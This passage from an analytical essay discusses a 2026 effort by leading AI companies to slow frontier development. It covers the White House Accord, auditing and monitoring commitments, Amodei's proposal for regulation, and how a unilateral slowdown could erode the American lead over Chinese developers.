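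*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. This suggests their race is more like an arms race that every side would prefer to end than a race against Carlsmith's locusts. But endorsing a slowdown required little of them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive, domestic and foreign competition, and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to carrying it out. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call, thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow.

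The companies faced both obstacles that Assadi describes. A fisher in Alanya can see whether someone has taken his spot, but an outsider can't easily see when a company starts training a model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, saying that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had also disclosed it in a share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier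 to check, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

Companies also have to trust one another to keep their promises. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These steps would make companies easier to monitor, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models.

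Amodei had by then concluded that only legislation could secure wide compliance, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. He proposed that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that a regulator be able to block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Such a regulator would have some of the authority that Hanson distrusts, though only over one industry in one country. OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). This proposal would guard people's control over the future without fixing what they value.

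Amodei also hopes to change what competition rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles Bostrom's idea of changing which agents do well, but without a central authority. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

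By early December, the companies had made more progress on monitoring than on restraint. This is weak evidence about Assadi's condition, which requires agreements that include every serious competitor and last far longer than a few months. But it does show that rivals can want to slow down and will accept some outside checks before any law requires them.

China is the largest gap. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and Chinese governments later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either may build. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and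 he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei's second essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If the American companies were a year away from some critical capability and agreed to work at half speed, they would reach it in two years, which would give them the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. Chinese developers working at full speed would get there at the same time if they started 12 months behind, and six months before the Americans if they started six months behind. An agreement among American companies alone could therefore use up their whole lead, unless chip restrictions slowed Chinese developers or China agreed to slow down too.
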